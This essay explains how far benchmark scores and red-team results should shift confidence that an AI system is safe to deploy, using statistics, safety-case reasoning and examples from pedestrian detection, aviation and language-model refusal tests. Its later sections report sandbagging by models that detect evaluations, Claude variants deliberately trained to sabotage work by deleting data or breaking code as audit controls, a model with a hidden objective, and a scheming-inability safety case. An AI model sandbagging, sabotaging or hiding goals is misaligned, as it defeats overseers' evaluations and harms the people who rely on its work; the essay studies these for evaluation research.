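# How much a benchmark score should change confidence that an AI system is safe to deploy

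## From a test score to a safety claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is an AI system's aggregate result on those items, usually a proportion or an average. Researchers first used benchmarks to compare systems, and a single number on a shared test serves that purpose well. Companies and regulators now also use the scores as evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, and that regulators have begun to treat these as their main empirical basis for oversight. A similar practice appears in object detection research, where *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes the share of people that a detector finds in images that pass a filter as a metric that "directly quantifies safety".

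The second task is harder because a score measures performance on one set of items, while the decision to deploy depends on how much harm the system will later cause on inputs nobody has seen yet.

Suppose a camera-based detector finds 990 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a set of street images. Its recall, the share of real pedestrians that it finds, is 99%. We can't infer from this how often a car with the detector will hit someone, because the ten misses might all be people on a distant pavement, or they might include a child directly in front of the bumper. Such a score can easily depend mostly on distant people. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) found that, of the clearly visible pedestrians in one widely used test set, only 348 stood within the braking distance of a car at 30 km/h, about 22 metres, while 1,269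 stood farther away. An overall figure can also hide a failure to detect a whole class of objects. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), which concerns a warning system for visually impaired or distracted pedestrians, holds that "recall governs safety" but cautions that a model can have strong overall recall and still miss every fire hydrant.

Suppose a tester sends a language model 520 harmful requests and the model gives no harmful answers. AdvBench, a public collection of such requests, contains 520, and Kaur uses this hypothetical result as a running example. A model that answers one harmful request in a thousand would still produce the same result more often than not. Real users also write in other languages, wrap requests in role-play and try again. If they send ten million harmful requests a year and the model answers one in 100,000, it gives 100 harmful answers a year, yet a test of 520 requests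 would almost never produce one.

Both numbers are still encouraging. A detector that misses every second pedestrian would not reach 99%, and a model that complies with one harmful request in ten would almost certainly comply with at least one of 520. The remaining question is how much confidence these numbers justify, and in which claims.

### What a safety claim has to name

Safety engineers distinguish harm from what leads to it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For example, a car that can fail to detect pedestrians is a hazard. Failing to detect one within braking distance is a hazardous event, and the collision is the harm.

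Many of the mistakes that lower a benchmark score will never hurt anyone. A hazard-relevant error is one that can lead to harm in the system's actual use, and the hazard-relevant error rate is the number of such errors per hour, kilometre or conversation of that use. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene in which a detector finds five of nine objects and raises no false alarms. Its precision, the share of detections that are correct, is therefore 100%. But two of the four missed objects are safety-critical at that moment. One of the missed objects is a cyclist, whom a collision would probably kill, and the paper's proposed metric gives the scene a score of zero.

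A deployment safety claim is a claim that a named harm will stay below a stated rate, in a stated use, over a stated period. "The model is safe" does not qualify, because nobody could say what observation would refute it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives an example that does, from aviation. A warning system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect No Entry signs and alert the crew. The probability of missing a sign must stay below 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. Engineers derive this limit from the failure probability allowed for the whole system, which they divide among its parts. Aviation guidance allows a failure with minor effects a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

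The period belongs in the claim because conditions drift. Pai's constant miss probability holds only for as long as the mix of inputs stays stable. The version belongs there too. Many applications run on a language model that another company maintains and can change without notice, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out, so last month's test may describe a system that no longer exists. For the two cases above, testable claims might read:

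- With detector version 3.1, on city streets at up to 30 km/h, missed pedestrians will cause fewer than one injury per ten million kilometres over the next year.
- In the public chat service, the March release of the model will give usable instructions for making a weapon in fewer than one in a million conversations over the next six months.

The claim about the language model does not extend to physical harm, because someone would still have to act on the instructions. Limiting the claim this way is legitimate as long as whoever writes it states the limit openly.

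Developers support such a claim with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Test results are one part of the safety case. Feakins and colleagues observe that aerospace systems are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

### The chain from score to harm

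Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found that an earlier safety case template for autonomous vehicles had no argument connecting its claim about a component to its claim about the whole vehicle. The sample claim for the vehicle was an average of at most 89 crashes per million miles. The sample claim for a component was that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. An argument connecting the two has to go through several intermediate quantities, and it needs two more terms. The test distribution is the mix of inputs in the benchmark, and the deployment distribution is the mix the system encounters in use.

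| Quantity | Pedestrian detector | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 990 of 1,000 pedestrians found | No harmful answer to 520 requests |
| True rate on the test distribution | Share missed in an endless supply of similar images | Share of harmful answers to an endless supply of similar requests |
| Rate on the deployment distribution | Share missed on the streets where the car drives | Share of harmful answers to the requests that users send |
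| Rate of hazardous events | Misses in the car's path that last too long for it to brake, per million kilometres | Usable dangerous answers to people who might act on them, per million conversations |
| Harm | Injuries and deaths | Injuries, deaths or other losses |

Most benchmark results stay in the top row. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use the proportion of passes and failures as their main or only metric.

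Estimating the true rate on the test distribution from the observed score is mostly ordinary statistics, assuming that the items are independent draws from a larger pool, that the system has not seen them before, and that the scoring is correct. Even this step can change conclusions. *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in the benchmark (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

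Applying a test result to deployment requires a different kind of assumption. Either use must resemble the test, or someone must know how the error rate varies between kinds of input and be able to reweight it. In both cases, the system must also behave in use as it did under test. Kaur shows that without some assumption of this sort, a clean result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use, because the inputs that trigger harm could be nearly absent from the test and common outside it. Reweighting alone can change a figure considerably. In the trials of *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), an emergency braking system commanded the brakes in 99.95% of avoidable collisions with a braking vehicle ahead, but in only 75.80% of those with something crossing the car's path. The combined figure is 97.5% if one avoidable collision in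 ten on real roads is a crossing, and 87.9% if half of them are.

To get from an error rate in use to a rate of hazardous events, one has to assume which errors matter, how often dangerous situations arise, and how errors combine over time. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car waiting to turn left. One bad frame may do nothing, while a run of bad frames that hides an oncoming vehicle can send the car into its path. For the aircraft sign detector, different assumptions about how errors combine can change the failure rate by a factor of about 2,000, even with the same recall per image. The detector examines twelve images and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six of them. With a recall of 90% per image and independent misses, Pai's formula gives about one failure in 20,000 signs, well within the requirement. But Pai acknowledges that the misses are not independent, because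 successive images of the same sign look alike. In the extreme case, where a sign missed once is missed in all twelve images, the system fails on one sign in ten. Pai keeps the independence assumption for setting the requirement but rules it out for verifying that a detector meets it.

The harm a language model does depends heavily on how often people make each kind of harmful request. Yu and colleagues multiply the failure rate in each category of request by that category's share of real conversations. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Weighting by frequency gives estimates of about 1 harmful answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hateful or toxic requests. The failure rate for hateful or toxic requests is about twice as high, but the estimated exposure is six times as high because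 people make those requests more often. These estimates assume that real requests are about as hard to refuse as the benchmark's.

To get from hazardous events to harm, an evaluator must estimate how often an event ends badly and how bad the outcome is. Yu and colleagues convert one benchmark result into an expected cost, for copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. A medium-sized platform handles about 3.6 million queries a year, of which roughly 1%, or 36,000, look like attempts to get around the model's safeguards. At the benchmark failure rate of 0.6%, these attempts produce 216 violations. About 0.2% of violations lead to litigation, or 0.43 cases a year. At some $31,600 in damages per case, the expected cost is on the order of $10,000 a year. This is probably too high because it treats every attempt to get around the safeguards as a request for copyrighted text, and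 Yu and colleagues offer it only as an order of magnitude. The estimate is useful because a critic can see each assumption and replace it.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

Since any of these assumptions may fail, a score changes confidence in a claim by degrees. Bayes' rule gives the amount, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The prior odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before anyone sees the result. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Then:

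posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reviewer gives the claim about the chat service a 25% chance of being true, which is prior odds of 1 to 3. She judges that a clean result on the 520 requests has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, so her posterior odds are 4 to 3 and her confidence rises from 25% to 57%. A colleague who starts at 1% and accepts the same likelihoods ends just below 4%.

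The number of bits of evidence is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One bit doubles the odds, so the clean result in this example, which quadruples them, provides two bits. Bits from independent results add. Kaur writes the odds as unsafe to safe, which gives a clean result a ratio below 1 but the same number of bits.

A perfect score is worthless as evidence if the reviewer thinks a clean result has probability 0.8 whether or not the model violates the claim, because the likelihood ratio is then 1 and the result provides zero bits. A score can also be reassuring without being perfect. Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% and finds that one harmful output among 520 favours the lower rate by 2.8 bits, because a tester would expect about five at the 1% rate.

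Whether a system is safe depends on what it will do, while evidence affects only how confident anyone should be about that. A system can therefore be unsafe despite strong evidence of safety, or safe when nobody has any evidence of it. Five bits of evidence multiply the odds by 32, but the colleague who began at 1% should still put the chance that the claim is true at only about 24%.

### When a low score is the good news

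A high score is reassuring in tests of refusal and detection, but in tests of dangerous capability, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, a low score is. If the model fails, its developer can argue that it will not cause that harm, whatever its users request, because it cannot carry out the attack. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out such an argument for offensive cyber capabilities. In 2024 AISI said that the models of the time lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability tests were enough. It added that much more capable models might require other arguments and evidence.

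Which flaws in a test are dangerous depends on whether a high score suggests safety or danger. Anything that inflates the score on a refusal or detection test makes the model look safer than it is. The model may have trained on the 520 requests, or the requests may be so crude that any model would decline them. If the answers to a capability test leak into training, the model looks more dangerous than it is, and the developer may lose time over a false alarm. A capability test makes a model look too safe when the score is too low. Testers may have written poor prompts or withheld useful tools, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which Kaur notes that models can do when they detect an evaluation.

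A positive control guards against part of this problem. Testers run the same procedure on a system known to have the dangerous capability. If they cannot elicit the capability from that system, their failure to find it in a new model is little evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often the test succeeds on them.

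The effect of a counterexample also depends on the kind of claim. One reproduced success is enough to refute a claim that a system can't do something. If the claim is that harmful answers occur in fewer than one in a million conversations, one harmful answer doesn't refute it by itself, because we also need to know how many conversations there were.

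## The most a result can show

How much a test result should change confidence depends on the number of items, the number of failures and the failure rates being compared. The calculation is simplest for a sound test, in which the items are independent, the scoring is correct and the system behaves as it would on any similar input. Few real tests meet all three conditions, so the figures for a sound test are mostly best cases.

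### The likelihood ratio for a count

Suppose a tester runs n items and sees k failures. If the failure rate is p, any particular sequence of k failures and n − k passes has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Now compare two candidate rates: s, the rate if the system is safe, and u, the higher rate if it is unsafe. The number of ways to arrange k failures among n items is the same in both cases, so it cancels. The likelihood ratio in favour of the safe rate is

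(s/u)ᵏ × ((1 − s)/(1 − u))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

and for a clean result, where k is zero, it is

((1 − s)/(1 − u))ⁿ

Kaur works this out for 520 harmful requests, comparing a failure rate of 1 in 100 with one of 1 in 200. Each pass multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, so 520 passes multiply them by 13.7. That is 3.8 bits of evidence, enough to raise a reviewer's confidence in the lower rate from 25% to 82%. Each failure roughly halves this multiplier, to 6.8 after one, 3.4 after two and 1.7 after three. With four failures, the result slightly favours the higher rate.

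A clean result is unlikely at either failure rate. Its probability is 7.4% if the model fails on 1 request in 200, and 0.5% if it fails on 1 in 100. The result is evidence for the lower rate only because it is even less likely at the higher one, which will matter once there is another possible explanation for a clean run.

For rarer failures, the same 520 requests provide very little evidence. A model that fails on 1 request in 1,000 passes all of them 59% of the time, and one that fails on 1 in 2,000 does so 77% of the time. A perfect score is therefore only 1.3 times as likely from the second model, and the reviewer who began at 25% confidence ends at 30%.

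Kaur defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds that a system is safe, within a given testing budget. For a benchmark, a result with no failures sets the ceiling on reassurance. Averaging or relabelling the recorded results afterwards can't raise that ceiling, but using a more sensitive judge can, because counting borderline answers as failures makes failures more common, so finding none is stronger evidence of safety.

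### How many items a claim needs

To multiply the odds by a factor F, a clean run needs about ln F/(u − s) items. Kaur's sample sizes assume that the safe rate is half the unsafe one:

| Aim of a clean run | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Multiply the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
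| Multiply the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Leave an unsafe system less than a 5% chance of a clean run | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

Detecting a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many test items. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is plenty for failures at around 1 in 100 but far too few for failures at 1 in 10,000. Even with 100,000 items, a clean run can't double the odds that a system is safe if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, so claims about very rare harms need other kinds of evidence.

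The factor also depends on which two failure rates we compare. When an unsafe system fails on 1 item in 100, a clean run of 520 items multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 1.6 if a safe system fails on 1 in 110, by 13.7 if it fails on 1 in 200, by 111 if it fails on 1 in 1,000, and by 186 if it never fails. A developer's report that a clean run "multiplied the odds by 100" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the two rates.

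Most deployment claims also cover a range of rates, so the probability of a clean result is an average over that range, weighted by how plausible each rate was beforehand. Suppose the claim is that a model fails on fewer than 1 request in 1,000. A reviewer expects a rate of 1 in 2,000 if the claim is true, and either 1 in 500 or 1 in 20, with equal probability, if it is false. The probability of 520 clean answers is 77% at 1 in 2,000, 35% at 1 in 500 and practically zero at 1 in 20. If the claim is false, the average probability is 18%, so the likelihood ratio is 4.4. The clean run nearly rules out a rate of 1 in 20 but is much weaker evidence against 1 in 500, which only just misses the target.

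Kaur finds that, with 520 items and a safe rate half the unsafe one, a run with one failure is stronger evidence than a clean run only when the unsafe rate is below about 1.33 in 1,000. At an unsafe rate of 1 in 10,000, one failure shifts the odds towards the unsafe rate by 0.96 bits, while a clean run shifts them towards the safe rate by only 0.04. One failure can't shift the odds towards the unsafe rate by more than one bit, because it is at most twice as likely under a rate that is twice as high. At 1 in 100, a clean run is stronger evidence than a run with one failure, and both favour the safe rate. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of items, so with 100,000 items it is about 7 in a million.

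### Bounds, beliefs and comparisons

A developer whose model had no failures on a benchmark might want to know how high the failure rate could still be, how much more confident to be that the model is safe, or whether it is safer than the old one. These questions require different calculations and sometimes very different numbers of test items, though people often treat them as the same.

The usual upper bound on the failure rate is the rate p at which a clean run, one with no failures in n items, would have only a 5% probability. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 520 clean items the exact bound is 0.57%, or 1 in 174, and for 2,100 it is 1 in 701. This bound can be calculated for any number of items, without choosing a pair of rates. But it can be too loose to help, as a bound of 1 in 174 is when the worry is a failure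 rate of 1 in 10,000.

A 95% bound is also easy to misread, because "95% confidence" has two meanings, which Salako and Zhao (2022) distinguish in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. In the classical sense, a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. In the Bayesian sense, there is a 95% probability that the system is better than the bound, and this depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. The two can coincide. An assessor who starts out thinking that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely will, after 520 clean items, put a probability of about 95% on a rate below 1 in 174. But that assessor began by giving such a low rate a probability of only 0.6%, which is oddly pessimistic for a model trained to refuse.

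The bound applies to single items, but causing harm may take a series of attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests that split a dangerous task into ordered milestones and start an AI agent, a system that acts over many steps, at each one. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten tries at each. At 97.5% confidence, its chance of success at each milestone could still be as high as about 9%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to succeed four times in a row, and the results support the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, an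 assumption the test can't check.

Comparing two models takes more requests than bounding the failure rate of one. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests and its successor on 0.5%. With 520 requests each, the expected numbers of failures are 5.2 and 2.6. The difference of 2.6 is smaller than its standard deviation of about 2.8. Kaur puts the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects a real difference of this size, at only 23%. To reach 80%, the tester needs about 3,679 requests per model, or 4,670 if the test must detect a difference in either direction.

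A benchmark can be large enough to put a useful upper bound on one model's failure rate but much too small to rank two models. A model that fails on 1% of requests has less than a 5% chance of answering 299 requests without a failure. But when a developer finds "no significant difference" between two models on a few hundred requests, one may easily be twice as harmful as the other.

### Tests that safe and unsafe systems both pass

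The failure rate in a test doesn't depend on the model alone. It also depends on the requests, on how hard the testers push and on how strictly a judge scores the answers. Kaur therefore replaces the two rates with two probabilities: the probability that the procedure draws out a failure if the system is unsafe, and the probability that it does so if the system is safe. The discrimination of the procedure, the number of bits that one clean trial provides, is

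log₂((1 − failure probability if safe)/(1 − failure probability if unsafe))

In a red-team campaign, experts attack a model to find its failures. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, an unsuccessful campaign is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one, which amounts to 3.2 bits of evidence that the model is safe. If unsafe models fail 1 in 1,000 requests from a fixed list and safe models fail 1 in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 answers without a failure to provide as much evidence. These are Kaur's illustrative numbers, not measurements of a real campaign, but they show why a few good attacks can provide more evidence than thousands of weak ones.

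If the campaign instead succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, its failure provides no evidence. Published attack success rates usually leave out this comparison. Evaluators also risk counting the same evidence many times. When an expert sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

A saturated test, on which nearly every system scores close to the limit of the scale, similarly does little to separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose every current model refuses all 520 requests in an old collection, including models that a determined user could easily get to comply. Another perfect score then provides almost no evidence of safety, and adding 5,000 requests of the same kind would hardly help. A saturated test can still expose an unusually bad model, because a failure on items that almost every model passes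 is surprising. In tests of dangerous capability, the problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, because the tasks may be too hard even for a dangerous model.

Positive controls are the most direct way to find out how often unsafe systems pass. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic trained three versions of its Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated agent ran a lighter version of the company's usual audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. A researcher who didn't know which models were which reviewed the results and correctly identified all five within two hours.

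On its own, the automated audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these didn't stand out in summaries and averages over thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other erratic behaviour. The researcher found the examples by reading the worst-scoring transcripts.

We can turn these counts into rough likelihood ratios. If the automated audit misses two saboteurs in three, a clean report multiplies the odds that a model is not a saboteur by at most 1.5, even if benign models never set off an alarm. With the researcher involved, the audit caught all three saboteurs. But an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three in a row about 5% of the time, and a clean report from it would multiply the odds by no more than 1.6. The true detection rate is probably much higher, but three controls aren't enough to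 establish that.

These controls were also fairly easy to catch, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained them to hide their behavior. But the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the comparison harder. Next to the released model, all three saboteurs would have stood out on average scores alone. Anthropic had earlier used a more secretive control, a model with a hidden objective, which four teams of researchers investigated without knowing the objective. A convincing control needs to resemble the danger the safety claim is about, including whatever would make that danger hard to find.

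### When the test itself may be broken

Sometimes a test would have returned a clean result whatever the system was like. A bug might make the judge mark every answer as harmless, or the requests might reach the model in a garbled form. The developer might also have repeated the test until it came out clean. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a paper on safety cases, would accept a run of passes as evidence only alongside a statement that no failures occurred outside that run, since almost any system will eventually pass N tests in a row. For example, a model that fails on 1 request in 100 will take about 18,500 requests on average to produce 520 clean answers in a row.

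Let d be the test doubt, the probability that the test would have returned a reassuring result whether or not the system is safe. Let A be the probability that a safe system gets a clean result from a sound test, and B the same probability for an unsafe system. If the test is equally likely to be broken in both cases, the likelihood ratio for a clean result is

(d + (1 − d)A)/(d + (1 − d)B)

The numerator of this fraction is at most 1 and the denominator is at least d, so the ratio is at most 1/d. For a reviewer with 10% test doubt, a clean result can multiply the odds by at most 10, even if the test has a million items.

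The actual update is often far below that ceiling. For 520 items and rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, A is 0.074 and B is 0.0054. If d is 0.1, the ratio is 0.166/0.105, or about 1.6, compared with 13.7 for a test known to be sound. A 10% chance that the test is broken removes most of the evidence because a broken test always produces a clean run, while a sound test rarely does so at either rate. If the reviewer thought the two rates equally likely, the clean result should raise her probability that the test is broken from 10% to 74%. Even a 1% chance that the test is broken would reduce the ratio to 5.4.

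Doubt about the test weakens a clean result much less when a safe system would almost never fail. If a safe system's failure rate is zero, a clean result with 10% doubt about the test multiplies the odds of safety by 9.5, close to the ceiling. That ceiling depends on the probability that the test passes everything when the system is unsafe. If the test is more likely to pass everything for unsafe systems than for safe ones, averaging that probability over all systems makes the evidence look too strong.

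### Why more clean items can weaken the update

With a sound test, every additional pass makes the safe rate more credible. With a doubtful test and two rates above zero, this stops being true. The table gives the factor by which a clean run multiplies the odds on 1 in 200 against 1 in 100:

| Clean items | Sound test | 1% test doubt | 10% test doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 280 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
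| 520 | 13.7 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 154 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | about 24,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A model that fails on 1 request in 200 has less than a 1% chance of getting through 1,000 requests without a failure. A broken test explains a clean run that long better than either of the failure rates being compared, and results from a broken test are no evidence for one rate over the other. When both rates are small and one is half the other, clean items, however many there are, can multiply the odds in favor of the lower rate by at most about (1 + 1/√d)/2, where d is the probability that the test is broken. That limit is 2.1 when d is 10% and 5.5 when d is 1%.

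Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police identity parades. They assumed that witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time, but that one parade in a hundred is so biased that they pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%, because further agreement increasingly points to a biased parade. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

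Confidence declines in this example because it considers only failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, and 2,000 clean answers would be very unlikely at either rate. Someone who saw that many clean answers would reasonably consider lower rates too. If the safe possibilities include a rate of zero, or one low enough to make a long clean run unsurprising, more passes can keep raising confidence in the claim. There is still a ceiling, because a perfect system and a broken test produce the same record. Gunn and colleagues add that if the faulty procedure still distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones a little, confidence can fall at first and recover later, as the weaker evidence accumulates.

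In a study of software testing, Salako and Zhao considered assessors who expect a system to fail about once in 10,000 uses and who see a 5% chance that its test results are positively correlated. As the system passes more tests without a failure, the confidence they can justify rises, peaks and eventually falls towards zero. A long run of passes could mean, for instance, that the tests are too easy or that the procedure for checking answers misses failures. The calculation deliberately assumes the worst case, in which the suspected correlation affects systems that are slightly too unreliable but would still pass nearly every test, so a typical assessor need not become so pessimistic.

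Salako and Zhao found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) that confidence levels off instead if the software might have no faults at all. Their example is a nuclear reactor protection system simple enough for an assessor to be 70% confident, before testing, that it is perfect. With a 5% suspicion of positive correlation between test results, their formula limits confidence to about 93%, however many clean tests follow. Such high prior confidence is easier to defend for a small protection system than for a large language model.

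### Estimating and reducing test doubt

Nobody can read d off a test report, but there are reasons not to set it at zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss the same difficulty in scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion is really giving its probability on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

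P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

If an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if a flawed argument is just as likely to overestimate the risk as to underestimate it, the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower than the estimate, but it can be far higher.

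A small chance that an evaluation is flawed can raise the expected failure rate well above the reported one. Suppose a test report supports a failure rate of 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the evaluation is flawed, in which case the expected rate is 1 in 1,000. The overall expected rate is then about 11 in a million.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that dose errors occur in 1% to 2% of administrations, even though a mistake there can kill someone. Neither figure is an estimate of d for an AI safety test, because some errors don't affect the conclusion and a test can also fail without an arithmetical mistake. But they make a test doubt of one in a million hard to defend. In a discussion of cybersecurity incidents,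 Anthropic has written that it still finds it challenging to identify the most concerning behaviours reliably in testing before release.

Repeating a flawed test doesn't remove the flaw. Gunn and colleagues give an example from cryptography, where programs use a randomised test to check that a number is prime. Each round wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the error rate to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray memory error can alter the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the probability of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion after the program has been in memory for a month, more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended error rate. More rounds don't reduce this risk, but error-correcting memory brings the total error rate much closer to the intended one.

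For AI tests, a positive control partly serves the same purpose. If the test catches a system known to be dangerous, it doesn't pass everything. But the control won't reveal a fault that affects only the new system. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% doubt about the test, half for general faults, such as a broken scoring script, and half for faults specific to the new model. A successful control rules out the general faults and leaves her with a doubt of about 5.3%, which raises the ceiling from 10 to 19. To raise it further, she needs a control more like the new model or another kind of evidence.

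A second line of argument can help if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the test. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, combined failure-free testing with a formal proof that a program meets its specification. In one plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt that remained after testing by two thirds. But whoever writes a faulty specification may also cause the test to accept wrong answers, so the two arguments can fail together. Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which adding a second, entirely supportive argument lowered overall confidence.

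Experienced reviewers may still be unwilling to put numbers on how strongly a result supports a safety claim. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) assessed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. For each test result, they asked whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the results moderately supported narrow claims about the model's behaviour on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment.

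Barrett and colleagues gave no likelihood ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about what the tests measured and whether the results would carry over. Those are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but a ceiling requires fewer estimates. If a reviewer can't defend a test doubt below 5%, a clean result can't multiply her odds by more than 20, whatever the other probabilities are.

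## Whether the score measures the property in the claim

A test can have plenty of items and faultless scoring and still be weak evidence for a safety claim, because it measures something other than the property in the claim. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property people take it to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. Researchers can't observe harmfulness directly either. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, point out that unsafe answers often have no objective label, so a judge has to infer harmfulness from signs such as actionable detail.

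Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe several ways to check construct validity. Four of them matter most for safety claims:

- Content validity: the items cover every important aspect of the property. A refusal test made up of single messages lacks it if the claim is about whole conversations, because users can work up to a harmful request gradually.
- Convergent validity: the scores agree with those from other tests of the same property. Two tests of whether models carry out harmful requests should rank the models similarly.
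- Discriminant validity: the scores don't just follow a different property. If a test of social bias ranks models in the same order as a test of reasoning, it may be measuring reasoning.
- Predictive validity: the scores forecast later behaviour. If one model gives fewer harmful answers than another in the test, it should also give fewer after release.

Researchers often use a rank correlation to measure how well two tests agree. It is 1 if both tests rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes, with a test that uses jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Across 19 models, the correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. This is decent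 evidence that both tests measure harmful compliance, but the models came from only eight developers, and the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

### From a keyword to harm

Suppose a tester asks a model for instructions for making a weapon, and a script searches the answer for phrases such as "I can't help with that". The developer reports the share of answers containing such a phrase as a refusal rate. In a press release, this becomes a claim that the model is harmless, and readers conclude that it won't cause harm. Each of these three steps changes what the same number is taken to mean. Yu and colleagues call this kind of structure a proxy of a proxy.

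The first change is from counting keywords to claiming that the model refused. A model can apologise and then give the instructions anyway, and the script will count that as a refusal. The script will also miss a refusal if the model declines in words that aren't on its list.

Refusal is also not the same as harmlessness. An answer to a harmful request may be too vague or wrong to use, and a flat refusal may be a bad response to someone in a suicidal crisis. In a trial benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health, Yu and colleagues scored qualities like empathy and understanding instead of counting refusals.

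Finally, the harm an answer does depends on who receives it, what they could have found elsewhere and whether they can act on it. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. This doesn't show that users' exposure to harm has halved, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to real outcomes.

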